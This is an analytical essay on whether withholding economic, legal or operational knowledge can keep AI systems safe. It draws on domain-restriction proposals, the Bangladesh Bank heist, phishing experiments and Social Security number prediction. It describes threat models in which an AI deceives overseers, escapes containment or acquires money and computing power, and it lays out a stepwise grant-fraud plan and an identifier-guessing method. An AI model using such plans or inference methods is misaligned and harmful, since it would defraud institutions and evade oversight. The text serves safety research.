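# General Theory or Operational Facts: Which Economic and Legal Knowledge Makes an AI System Dangerous

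## The two levels of knowledge and the AI systems in question

A domain-restricted AI system learns from, or has access to, only the knowledge of a chosen field, such as mathematics or materials science. AI safety researchers have proposed such systems for more than a decade, hoping to get useful work from a very capable machine without giving it the knowledge it would need to deceive people or act against them. A system that designs alloys, for example, has no obvious need to know about banks. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, learns from a vast range of human writing, which includes economics, contract law and facts about particular companies as well as chemistry.

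Proponents of restriction have written mostly about knowledge of human minds and less about knowledge of human institutions, such as markets, courts, firms and government offices. Knowledge of institutions ranges from general theory, such as the textbook explanation of why a shortage pushes prices up, to operational facts, such as the password to a company's bank account. Someone who wants to keep an AI system harmless by withholding knowledge has to decide whether the danger comes from the theory, the facts, or both.

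### Proposals for keeping a system ignorant

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for keeping AI systems ignorant about people. A human model, roughly, is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people prefer, approve of or do. In their main example, an advanced AI system designs the mass transit network for a new city. The engineers first test it on fake city data, and the designs look good. This is decent evidence that the designs are good if the system has learned about transport but nothing about people. But if it also models the people who will judge the designs, it may have tailored the designs to win their approval, so their inspection is no longer an independent check.

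The same argument covers activities that nobody planned to inspect. A system with a good psychological model can infer which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook, which makes it easier to hide what it is doing or to break out of a supposedly secure computer. Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that their arguments were decisive. They also admitted that a system meant to be ignorant of humans can still learn something about them from its tasks, because a transit network is built for human riders and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

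Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a training scheme along these lines called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to check that it thinks about nothing outside those subjects. Hubinger expected the best STEM AIs, taken to the limit, to have goals that put them at odds with humans, but he hoped that such goals would be easier to prevent in practice in a system without models of humans. He also noted that a model that considers only permitted topics could still build a second model that considers others. And a STEM AI could not help to align later AI systems with people, since its safety comes from not thinking about people.

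The most mechanical version is older. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, started from an AI system that can already improve other AI systems. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify a thing.) The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Have the system rewrite itself to be as small as possible, on condition that the result still passes broad tests of learning ability after suitable teaching.
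2. Vocabulary and other bulky facts drop out, because teachers can put them back later. What remains is a nearly empty but very capable learner.
3. Teach copies of the learner one specialty each, from a curriculum that people have audited.
4. Return each copy to a saved state after every task, so that what it picks up from one task does not carry over to the next.

Drexler calls this way of controlling inputs knowledge metering. He thinks it could work because some facts are contingent, meaning they depend on how history happened to go, and no amount of intelligence can produce them from nothing. A learner with no linguistic evidence cannot write a dictionary, because it cannot tell whether the dictionary should be of English, Chinese or Klingon. A plan that is both specific and directed at the outside world has to contain a lot of contingent information, so a system without that information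 cannot contain the plan. But metering controls only what a system receives, not what it infers. Drexler conceded that, for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

These are design sketches. None of the three works reports an experiment, and Drexler's procedure assumes a self-improving AI as its raw material.

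A narrow system may still know about institutions, depending on why it was made narrow. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends specialised language models because they are less likely to give confident wrong answers outside their field, and it counts law and finance among the fields where this would help. A specialist in finance is as narrow as a specialist in theorem proving, but it has exactly the knowledge that a STEM AI is supposed to lack. Another approach to safety restricts a system's incentives instead of its knowledge. The research organisation LawZero describes a "Scientist AI" that learns from human text but estimates probabilities and gains nothing from influencing what happens next.

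### Why institutions are a separate worry

The manipulator in *Thoughts on Human Models* targets a person. But if the alloy-designing system began seeking more computing power for itself, it would need a provider willing to rent out machines, a way to pay, and somebody with the legal capacity to sign. A detailed model of one engineer's psychology might help it persuade the engineer to sign, but that model wouldn't include whether the engineer's signature binds the company or the sum above which the finance department requires a second signature.

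Institutions provide the money, contracts and authority that a plan needs. A bank turns an instruction into a payment, and a court turns a claim into an order that officials will enforce. Much of this works the same way whoever handles the request, so a system could learn it from statutes and manuals with hardly any model of what people feel. Knowledge of institutions is not fully separate from knowledge of people, since economics is partly a theory of how people respond to incentives, and people apply the rules. But a filter that removed every psychology textbook would still leave the material on company law.

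Drexler's report includes a standard list of academic disciplines that makes the same point. Psychology and economics appear under the social sciences, while business, law and public administration appear under the professions. Drexler presumed that the only knowledge his distilled learner must keep falls under the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. On that list, withholding psychology is one decision and withholding institutional knowledge is at least four more. (Economics is awkward here, because a good part of its theory is mathematics.)

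*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), a position paper, deals with institutions more directly. It splits an agent's impact on the world into contributions from intelligence, knowledge and control. Control is the set of actions the agent can actually execute, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorizations. Luuk argues that manipulating one operator achieves little in an organisation that divides authority among several people and verifies identities independently. If that is right, how much a successful deception achieves depends on the rules about who may approve what, and those rules are institutional knowledge.

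Luuk also argues for withholding critical knowledge but does not specify which knowledge. The accompanying simulation represents an agent's knowledge as a single number, which starts at either 70 or 10 per cent of an abstract space of a hundred dimensions. It therefore does not distinguish general theory, such as the contents of a textbook, from operational facts, such as a password.

### General theory, rule text and operational facts

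General theory is textbook knowledge of how markets, courts and bureaucracies work in principle. Operational facts are the particulars someone needs to act on one target, such as accounts, addresses, staff, contract terms, schedules and weaknesses. Rule text falls between the two. It is the published wording of a particular statute, regulation or contract, or the code of a particular program that holds money.

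Six examples run from the general end to the particular end.

| Item | Level | What it is specific to | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | General theory | Nothing in particular | Anyone |
| How a court injunction works | General theory | A broad legal tradition, at most | Anyone |
| A section of a tax code | Rule text | One country | Anyone |
| A smart contract's source code | Rule text | One program and the money in it | Anyone, if the developers publish it |
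| A named clerk's approval limit | Operational fact | One person in one office | Some colleagues |
| An account password | Operational fact | One account | The account holder |

An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do or stop doing something. A textbook can explain what a claimant has to show to get one without mentioning any actual dispute. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its code.

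A middle level is needed because the tax code doesn't fit clearly into either of the other two. It is specific to one country and contingent in Drexler's sense, since nobody could derive the wording of a particular deduction from economic theory, any more than they could derive the vocabulary of Chinese. Those are reasons to group it with passwords. But the government publishes it, it applies to every taxpayer in the country, and lawyers teach it to students, which are reasons to group it with textbooks. A developer who removed "specific facts" from a training set would have to remove all published law or keep it all, and couldn't tell from the phrase which to do.

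The border between rule text and operational facts is still a bit fuzzy. A bank's published standard terms are rule text, while the price in one unpublished supply agreement is an operational fact, although both are contract terms. Smart contracts are closest to the border. Their code is a rule because the program applies it to anyone who sends a transaction, but each contract also controls a specific sum of money. A flaw in the code is a weakness of one target, so it is an operational fact even where the code is rule text.

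Facts at the bottom level also differ in whether there is a reason behind them. An approval limit usually has one, such as the size of the office's budget or the seniority of the clerk, while a well-chosen password is arbitrary.

### Bostrom's data hazards and idea hazards

This distinction resembles an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2009), which covers the risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, and Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without a detailed specification, such as the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, or of growing bacteria across a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. Bostrom wrote that the idea may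 be enough guidance for "a suitably prepared developer", who can figure out the details.

Both distinctions go from the general to the detailed, and Bostrom's remark about figuring out the details applies to institutions as well as to bombs. But they match only loosely, because "specific" can mean either detailed or limited to one target. A pathogen's sequence is detailed, yet it is dangerous to people almost anywhere. A password concerns one target and is useless once the holder changes it.

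General theory is not quite an idea hazard either. The fission bomb is a single potent idea, useful only to someone who already knows the physics, and general theory such as supply and demand is more like the physics. The legal counterpart of the bomb would be a particular scheme, such as combining two tax provisions that nobody had thought to combine. General theory is part of what makes a reader "suitably prepared" to carry out that scheme.

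Bostrom's closest example of an operational fact is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the family will return. Bostrom calls this an "enemy hazard", a category from a separate classification that sorts hazards by the kind of harm and the relation between the parties. He meant the two classifications to overlap, so the burglar's knowledge can also count as specific data. Rule text doesn't obviously fit as either a general idea or specific data. The closest category is "attention hazard", the extra risk from pointing out an especially potent item among things that are already public. A tax code is public, and most of the work of exploiting it is finding the right section.

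### The harm to be judged

Knowledge is dangerous only relative to some harm. The harm considered here is a resource-acquiring plan, a sequence of actions by which a system would gain money, computing power, legal standing or influence. Because such gains are useful for almost any goal, Hubinger's worry about STEM AI applies even if nobody gave the system a sinister purpose. A chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen also does harm, but the knowledge involved is biology, and the harm need not involve a court or a bank.

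To carry out a plan, an AI system needs a way to act or communicate as well as knowledge. Luuk takes it as an axiom that an agent that can do neither has negligible effect on the world, however much it knows. But few useful systems are that isolated, since even one that only answers questions communicates, and people act on its answers.

Which level of knowledge enables the plan, given some channel? A general understanding of credit and contract may be most of what a system needs, or the system may be able to do nothing until it has a particular account and a particular person to write to.

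A system that has knowledge at one level may be able to infer knowledge at another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which deals with how developers argue that a system is safe enough to use, defines a "knowledge-limited" system as one that can neither access nor infer information beyond its authorised domain. Deleting account numbers from the training data removes access but does not prevent inference. According to Luuk, Bostrom held in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from little evidence, so withholding information is an unreliable safeguard. Luuk replies that reasoning has to wait for confirmation, citing the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. However, an operational fact such as a clerk's approval limit may be much easier to test than the existence of a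 new particle.

Finally, developers who filter a model's training text must choose what to remove. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes work in which researchers filtered out stand-ins for bioweapons material. Developers could filter out textbooks, statutes or details about named targets, but each has legitimate uses that would also be lost. Without any economics, the alloy designer could not determine whether a cheaper metal would be worth the loss in strength.

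## What a plan to gain money or control needs to know

A plan to acquire resources can begin legally. Suppose an AI system wants more computing power and seeks a government research grant to pay for it, working through a company whose staff act on its advice. The system has to know that such grants exist, choose an office to apply to, work out how to approach it, get the grant paid, and keep the money when the company is audited. Each step draws on all three levels of knowledge.

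| Step | General theory | Rule text | Operational facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an opportunity | Governments subsidise research that firms would underfund | The scheme's eligibility rules | Which scheme has money left this year |
| Choose a target | An office under pressure to spend its budget may check less | How the office must rank applicants | Which office is short of reviewers |
| Gain access | Companies act through people with authority to sign | Whom the law allows to bind a company | An eligible company and the name of its signatory |
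| Carry out the transaction | Payment follows approval and paperwork | The application form and its attachments | The deadline, the case officer, the receiving account |
| Keep the proceeds | Auditors check samples, and funders can reclaim money | The repayment clause and its time limit | Which claims the auditor will check, and when |

A planner with a different scheme could reuse most of the general theory, some of the rule text and hardly any of the operational facts.

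General theory probably matters most at the first step of a plan, because a system that has never learned that governments subsidise research has no reason to look for a grant. Operational facts matter most in the middle, because an application without a signatory or an account number will fail however well the applicant understands public finance. But a planner can also use general theory to work out which facts it lacks. A system that knows companies act through signatories can infer that it needs a name, and roughly where to look for one, even if it can't guess the name.

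### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used them to send payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds the country's dollar reserves. Das and Spicer, who investigated the case for Reuters in 2016, put the orders at $951 million. The thieves got about $81 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). The department attributes the theft to hackers working for the North Korean government.

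Much of the finer detail comes from Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a civil suit against the Philippine bank that received the money. Both complaints are accusations, and Bangladesh Bank filed the second to recover its money.

Most of what the thieves needed to know about banking is in any description of correspondent banking. A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank and passes payments on to it. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank in this case, had no account at the New York Fed, so a payment from the Fed to an RCBC customer had to go first to a commercial bank where RCBC did have an account. Banks send payment instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network that links more than 11,000 institutions.

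The thieves seem to have studied correspondent banking much as a student would. According to the Justice Department, someone using an account linked to North Korea prepared for thefts from other banks by looking up the identifying codes of a Vietnamese bank and a correspondent bank, checking another correspondent's time zone, and visiting an online SWIFT user guide. The FBI agent who wrote the affidavit concluded that the group "understood correspondent banking".

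The hackers took much longer to learn the particulars. They began looking at banks in Bangladesh in October 2014, sixteen months before the theft. They were inside Bangladesh Bank's network by March 2015, and by June one of their email accounts held the addresses of 37 of the bank's employees. Bangladesh Bank alleges that they spent the rest of the time learning about the specific systems they would need.

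They also needed somewhere to send the money. On 15 May 2015, accomplices in the Philippines opened five US dollar accounts under false names at one RCBC branch, put $500 in each, and left them untouched for almost nine months. The account numbers are operational facts, but no research could have found them before the accomplices opened the accounts.

The calendar also helped the thieves. The weekend in Bangladesh falls on Friday and Saturday. They sent their orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when most staff in Dhaka had gone home and it was still morning in New York. By the time the New York Fed asked about some of the payments, it was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka and the weekend had begun. Staff there discovered the fraud on Saturday and wrote to an email address that the New York Fed monitored only on weekdays. RCBC closed on Monday for Chinese New Year, and by the end of Tuesday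 the accounts that had received money were almost empty. These dates and office hours are hardly secret, but a banking textbook wouldn't list them.

The text of the rules mattered most for keeping the proceeds. The money disappeared into casinos, which Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not cover at the time. The Philippine Congress extended the law to them in 2017.

It is unclear how much of this an outsider could have learned alone. Das and Spicer report that a panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government suspected some inside help, though it gave no details, and Bangladesh Bank accuses staff at RCBC, the receiving bank, of helping too. The criminal investigation in Bangladesh has been slow, and in August 2026 a Dhaka court was still setting a date for the investigators' report, according to BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026).

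### What went wrong for the thieves

Bangladesh Bank counts 36 orders that evening, only one of which named the intermediary bank that the payment had to pass through. The New York Fed rejected the other 35. About an hour after sending the last of them, the thieves began resending 34 with the names filled in. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) gives a slightly different count, with all 35 rejected orders sent again. Either way, the New York Fed paid five orders worth $101 million and stopped 30.

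These people understood correspondent banking and apparently knew that a payment needs an intermediary, so it is odd that they didn't specify which one. But banks give this kind of detail to anyone who has to pay their customers, so the omission delayed them by an hour or two.

What stopped the 30 orders, worth about $850 million, was a coincidence. The receiving accounts were at RCBC's branch in Jupiter Street, in Manila, so the word Jupiter appeared in the branch's address. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer found that the match made staff at the New York Fed look harder at the orders. (The same word was in four of the five orders that the Fed paid, but those had gone through automatically before anyone looked.)

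The part about Jupiter rests on unnamed sources, but Bentley reports that the New York Fed confirmed it blocked the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. Staff had another reason for suspicion, because most of the thieves' orders paid individuals. According to Das and Spicer, none of the 285 payment instructions Bangladesh Bank had sent over the previous eight months did. On the Thursday, the New York Fed had already queried twelve of the thieves' orders, noting that the beneficiaries were individuals.

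The fifth payment, $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, failed because somebody misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the error prompted the intermediary Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank, which led to the money being returned.

A street name and a spelling mistake, with some help from the unusual payees, saved about $870 million. More banking theory would not have helped the thieves avoid any of these problems. They could have compared the branch's address with the public sanctions list, and after most of a year inside the network they could presumably have noticed that the bank did not pay individuals. They had the access and the time, but they overlooked details that did not look important until somebody in New York noticed them.

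### A simple model of missing knowledge

The following model is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that each of the five steps succeeds, given that the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan's overall chance, P, is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If a fact that the fourth step requires is missing on the day of the attempt, that step's chance falls to zero and so does P, whether the missing fact is a bank's name or a password.

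The difference appears when the planner tries to get the fact back. If each attempt succeeds with probability r and the planner can make n attempts, the chance of regaining the fact is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and P is 59 per cent of that.

Let r be 90 per cent for a fact that is easy to regain, such as the name of an intermediary bank, and 5 per cent for one that is hard to regain, such as the current password of somebody who can authorise payments. In the last column, each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the target and ending the plan, and the planner keeps trying until it regains the fact or the plan ends.

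| Missing fact | P after 3 attempts | P after 30 attempts | P with no limit on attempts but a risk of alerting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to regain (r = 90%) | 59% | 59% | 56% |
| Costly to regain (r = 5%) | 8% | 46% | 30% |

Withholding the fact that is easy to learn achieves almost nothing. Withholding the one that is hard to learn loses most of its effect against a planner who can try thirty times, though it seems to offer strong protection at first. This matters particularly for AI systems, because boredom doesn't stop software from repeating a search. The chance of getting caught while looking keeps the values in the last column down, so withholding a fact protects a target better if a failed attempt to learn it raises an alarm.

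Removing general theory could weaken all five steps, though it may not set any one of them to zero. If every step fell from 90 to 70 per cent, P would drop to about 17 per cent. That is a bigger drop than the patient planner suffers when the costly fact is withheld, provided the planner can't get the theory back. Anyone with a library card can get a banking textbook, but a domain-restricted system with no access to outside text would have to work the theory out for itself.

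The formula leaves out two things that helped the thieves. It treats a plan as a single attempt that succeeds or fails, but they sent dozens of orders, and the few that got through brought them $81 million. It also assumes one target. The Justice Department links the same group to intrusions at banks in Vietnam, the Philippines, Africa and Southeast Asia. A planner who lacks a fact about one bank may simply move on to another, and the general theory goes along unchanged. (With smart contracts, where anyone can often read the target's code, even the facts can be cheap.)

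### Experiments that vary the facts

In experiments on deceiving and persuading people, researchers can vary how much the writer of a message knows about its reader. This comes closer to testing whether a plan needs a particular fact than studying the theft does, because nobody can rerun the theft with that fact missing. The experiments apply mainly to the third step, since gaining access often means getting a particular person to do something.

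*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 101 volunteers, mostly students or others connected to universities. Spear phishing uses fraudulent messages to get a particular person to click a link or reveal something. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups and sent them emails. The volunteers expected marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards.

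| Email | What the writer used about the recipient | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | A connection to a university | 12% |
| Human expert, one email for the whole group | University and a general interest in research | 54% |
| AI system, one email per person | Recent projects, specific interests, collaborators | 54% |
| AI system with human corrections | The same | 56% |

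Personal facts can't explain the whole rise from 12 to 54 per cent, because the control email was also written differently from the others. The researchers began with spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs accepted it, while the expert followed established guidance on credibility and persuasion. The design can't show how much of the 42-point difference comes from better writing.

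The comparison between the expert and the AI system is more informative. The expert knew roughly what the recipients had in common and wrote one email for about 25 people. The AI system had a profile of each person and did no better. This isn't a clean test either, because the writer changed as well as the facts, and in groups this small one person changes the result by four percentage points. Still, if detailed profiles had a huge effect beyond that of basic ones, it would probably have shown. Recipients did notice the details. About 40 per cent of the survey answers in both AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, against about 20 per cent in the expert's group and none in the control group.

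The experiment also shows what it costs to regain such facts. Heiding and colleagues took about 23 minutes to gather each profile by hand, plus 10 to write the email. The automated tool did both jobs for about four cents, and its information was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. In the model above, these facts count as cheap, at least for people with a public profile. But the volunteers had already stated their affiliation and field, which made it easy for the tool to find the right person.

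*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails based on public social media data. It did not count clicks, because sending such emails to their intended targets raises serious ethical concerns. It compared the emails with real spear-phishing emails that someone else had written, so, like the 2024 experiment, it changed the writer as well as the facts.

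Political persuasion gave a different result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that personalisation helped, but the gains were small next to those from using larger models and from training models specifically to persuade. The study tried three ways of giving a chatbot personal information. The simplest put a participant's starting opinion, as a score from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it into the chatbot's instructions. Another trained the model further on conversations that came with such opinions and nine pieces of demographic and political information, such as age and party. The third used the personal data to train a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

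The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. The methods that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to increase the number of these claims it made. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the useful facts were about the political issue rather than the person it was talking to.

The difference is probably because personal facts serve another purpose in a phishing email. Someone who opens an email from a stranger has to decide whether it is genuine and meant for them, and a correct detail about their work is evidence that it is. A participant in a political conversation has already agreed to talk, and the chatbot isn't pretending to know them. It doesn't need to know their age or party to get a hearing, and its argument still has to be good. A phisher has only one attempt, while the chatbot can learn what it needs during the conversation because people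 explain their views when they argue.

Neither experiment tests this explanation, but it fits the expert's result. Once an email was relevant enough to pass as genuine, further details added little. The explanation also fits the bank theft. According to the Justice Department, the hackers sent staff at Bangladesh Bank and other banks in the country nearly identical job enquiries, with no sign of research into each reader. The operational facts the hackers depended on were the email addresses.

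## Inferring specific facts from general theory

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank collected staff email addresses, but they may not have needed to collect every one. Many organisations build addresses from staff names in a fixed pattern, so somebody with one address and a list of names can work out most of the rest. If a developer deleted the addresses from a training set, a system with the pattern and the names could still infer most of them.

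### Four kinds of operational fact

How much a planner can infer depends on the fact. Operational facts fall into roughly four kinds.

| Kind | How a planner stands towards it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | It follows from theory and rule text | The last day for an appeal, given the date of the ruling |
| Guessable | Only a few values are likely | A clerk's approval limit, which is probably a round number |
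| Findable | Somebody has published it or will tell anyone who asks | The intermediary bank for payments to RCBC |
| Secret | Somebody chose it at random, or the few people who know it keep quiet | A well-chosen password, or a company's unannounced bid for a rival |

Whether a fact can be derived or looked up depends partly on the system doing the planning. A system that has never read any procedural law can't derive the appeal deadline, and a system with no network connection can't look up the intermediary bank. Looking things up is easy with a connection, and in 2026 AI agents with network access obtained details about their targets on their own.

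The two sorts of secret also differ in whether theory helps someone guess them. It doesn't help with the password, but it can help with the unannounced bid, because the bidder has reasons for the price it chooses. Someone who understands takeovers knows that the bidder has to offer more than the current share price and can't offer much more than the rival is worth to it. That narrows the bid to a range of prices, so the secret begins to look guessable.

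### Bits and guesses

Entropy measures how uncertain a guesser is about a fact. If a fact X can take several values, and the value x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

When N values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit. A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values, and if all are equally likely, its entropy is about 33 bits. Guessing them one at a time takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about five billion.

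Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns Y. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon called it equivocation and used it to measure how unsure an enemy remains about a message after intercepting the coded version.

Suppose a bank's account numbers have ten digits. The first four identify the branch, the next five number its accounts in the order customers open them, and a formula produces the last digit from the other nine to catch typing errors. The branch opens eight accounts a day.

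| What the guesser knows | Values left | Entropy | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number has ten digits | 10 billion | 33.2 bits | 5 billion |
| Also the branch code | 1 million | 19.9 bits | 500,000 |
| Also the formula for the last digit | 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 50,000 |
| Also the numbering order, and which numbers the branch issued on the day | 8 | 3 bits | 4.5 |

The branch code and the formula are rule text, if the bank publishes them. The last reduction requires specific facts: the day the customer opened the account and some other account numbers from around that day. General theory contributes only the suspicion that a busy office will number things in order, but without it nobody would think to ask for the date.

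Now suppose the bank picks each number at random, without regard to branch, date or anything else. Then knowing any body of theory T doesn't change the probability of any value, so H(X | T) = H(X) and all 33 bits remain. Intelligence can reduce a guesser's uncertainty to the conditional entropy but no lower, because conditional entropy already assumes that the guesser draws every conclusion T allows and, as Shannon pointed out, has unlimited time for analysis. This is a more exact version of Drexler's point that nobody can write a dictionary of a language without evidence of that language.

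The argument fails if the random value has observable effects. In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a random rule for replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such keys, or 88 bits. Shannon estimated that fifty letters of coded English usually leave only one plausible message, because English uses some letters and combinations far more than others. With fifteen letters, many messages remain plausible. General knowledge of English is therefore usually enough to decode a fifty-letter message without being given the key.

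Entropy is also an imperfect guide to the number of guesses. *Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994) proves that for an entropy H of at least two bits, even the best strategy needs an average of at least ¼ × 2ᴴ + 1 guesses, but that entropy gives no useful upper limit on this average. Suppose 99 per cent of customers keep the same default ten-digit code and the rest choose theirs at random. The entropy is only about 0.4 bits, but the average number of guesses is about 50 million, because the few random codes take so long to find. A thief with a choice of victims would ignore that average, since the first guess works on 99 customers out of 100. A more useful measure is the share of targets for which a guesser can find the code within a given number of attempts.

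### Predicting Social Security numbers

Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, measured this kind of inference for a real identifier. The US government introduced the nine-digit Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Businesses later accepted it as evidence of identity, which made it sensitive even though nobody had designed it to be secret.

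The scheme for assigning Social Security numbers was public. The first three digits, the area number, depended on the applicant's postal address, and populous states had many area numbers (New York had 85). The next two, the group number, followed a fixed published order. The last four were a serial number from 0001 to 9999. People outside the Social Security Administration (SSA) had used the scheme to tell roughly where and when the agency had issued a number. Acquisti and Gross conjectured that they could do the reverse and infer a number from a place and date.

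Their conjecture came from an antifraud measure that, from the late 1980s, let parents apply for a baby's number while registering the birth. If most parents did so, babies born in the same state in the same week would get similar numbers.

To test this, the researchers needed numbers whose owners' birth dates they knew. They used the Death Master File, a public list of people whose deaths the SSA had recorded, with their names, dates of birth and numbers. One of the file's purposes is to expose impostors who use a dead person's number. The method had four steps:

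1. Sort the records by state and then by date of birth.
2. For each target, take the people born in the same state within a window of days around the target's birthday, leaving out the target's own record.
3. Predict the first five digits as the combination that appears most often among those people.
4. Fit a trend to their serial numbers by date of birth, read off the target's likely serial number, and try its neighbours one at a time on either side.

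They ran this on more than half a million records.

| What the method got right | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits, one attempt | 7% | 44% |
| All nine digits, up to 100 attempts | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| All nine digits, fewer than 1,000 attempts | 0.8% | 8.5% |

Accuracy varied widely around the averages. Small states issue numbers slowly, which makes their numbers easier to predict. The first attempt at the first five digits was right for 90 per cent of Vermont records from 1995, against 2 per cent of California records from 1980. Acquisti and Gross put the entropy of a Social Security number at 30 bits for somebody with no other knowledge. For somebody who knew the pattern and the birth data, it was as little as 11 bits, or about 2,000 equally likely values, in the most predictable states.

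The method also worked on living people. Using dates of birth and home towns from the public profiles of 621 students, it guessed the first five digits correctly on the first attempt for 6.3 per cent of them, about the rate that dead people's records would predict for people of the same ages and states.

The method still failed most of the time. Even in the younger group, more than 90 per cent of complete numbers were not guessed within 1,000 attempts. Some people had applied late or after immigrating, so their numbers did not match their birthdays. The numbering scheme also had an irregularity. Kestenbaum (2012), in *Consequences of Social Security Number Randomization*, disclosed that the serial numbers ran 0001, 0002, 0003, 0004, 2000, 0005 and so on. The agency, where Kestenbaum worked, drew every fifth number from a different range because it considered this important for its statistical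 sampling. Acquisti and Gross did not know this, and no general theory of bureaucracy would have suggested it, so perhaps a fifth of the serial numbers lay well off the trend they fitted.

An SSA spokesman called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration", according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*. In *Social Security Numbers are Not Random* (2009), the security writer Bruce Schneier instead objected that the numbers were never really secret, and that anyone who wanted a million of them would sooner break into one of the many databases that store them. A planner will take the easiest route, so a prediction method matters only if it is easier than the alternatives, as it might be for a system with no way into those databases.

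### Random assignment and Kerckhoffs's principle

On 25 June 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning Social Security numbers at random. According to Kestenbaum, the computer draws from a pool that started with about 423 million unused numbers. Guessing a number drawn from that initial pool would take about 210 million tries on average (28.7 bits of uncertainty), and knowing the applicant's birthday and state no longer helps.

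The agency achieved this without hiding anything. The Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* explains which numbers the new method can and can't produce, and the old list of group numbers remains available as a record of numbers issued before the change. Knowing how the new scheme works doesn't help a reader infer anyone's number. But the change protects only people who received their first number after it took effect. Everyone else kept their old number, which is as predictable as before.

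The agency had announced its plan in 2007, two years before the paper, and the spokesman said in 2009 that the reasons for it had nothing to do with the paper. Kestenbaum nevertheless wrote that the plan came largely from worry about thieves exploiting patterns in the numbers, and he gave the paper as an example.

Random assignment also prevented some harmless inferences. Two-thirds of twins born in 2010 had consecutive Social Security numbers, and the SSA used this pattern to help identify twins in its records. Kestenbaum thought the change was necessary, though he expected the agency's existing method to miss about a sixth of the pairs it would previously have found.

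Cryptographers had reached the general lesson more than a century earlier. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023) writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public. Shannon likewise assumed that the enemy knows the system. He defended this assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, because somebody will eventually discover how the system works.

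Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change their keys easily. Petitcolas generalises the two requirements by arguing that every secret is a place where security can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. The old Social Security number met neither requirement, because it followed a public pattern and its holder could change it only in special circumstances.

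An institution can apply the principle to more than passwords. If a funder audits every claim above $50,000, a fraudulent applicant who learns the rule will claim $49,000. If the funder picks claims by lottery, it can publish the method and the applicant still can't tell whether a claim will be audited. But many operational facts can't be protected this way. A bank has to tell its customers when it is open, and an office can't set a clerk's approval limit by lottery.

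Kerckhoffs's principle is also advice to whoever runs the target, and the developer of an AI system can't make every bank randomise its account numbers. The argument shows that a bank would be foolish to rely on every possible adversary being ignorant. It doesn't show that withholding theory from a particular AI system is useless, because a developer may be concerned with only one system and have some control over what it reads.

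### What language models have inferred

Removing facts from training data is a weaker control if a model can reconstruct them. Suppose a training set omits a clerk's approval limit but includes several hundred payment records. If every payment up to $9,900 has one signature and every payment of $10,200 or more has two, the limit is almost certainly $10,000, although no single record contains it.

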